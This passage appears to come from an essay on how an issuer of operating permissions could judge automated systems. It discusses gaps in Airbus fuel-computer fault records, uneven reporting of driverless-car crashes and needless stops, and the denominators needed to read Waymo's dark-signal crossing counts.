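Even the automatic records had gaps. The flight recorder checked the fuel computers' fault status only every four seconds, so it could miss a shorter fault. The report printed after each flight showed only the first occurrence of a given message. Each fuel computer kept just its last eight faults, and the many failed valve commands overwrote earlier faults that might have explained the failure. Both computers later passed their bench tests, and the investigators never found the original cause. Airbus changed the software to keep the first eight faults instead. An issuer would need both the first and the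 latest faults, because the first may show the cause and the latest may show the system's present condition.

Reporting of road incidents is uneven in a different way. Companies in the United States must report certain crashes of driverless cars to the federal government, but a near miss may be recorded only in the company's own data. A needless stop may become public only if it blocks traffic or somebody films it. Comparing published crashes with published stops would therefore be a poor way to judge whether a fleet drives too boldly or too cautiously.

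Counts also need a suitable denominator. More than 7,000 crossings in one day is good evidence that Waymo's cars could usually handle dark signals, but the count doesn't show how many cars waited or for how long. To set the length of a permission, an issuer would need a record of every time a car reached the edge of its envelope, including whether the car detected this, what it did next, and whether it needed to stop. The need to stop is especially hard to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a stopped car had continued.
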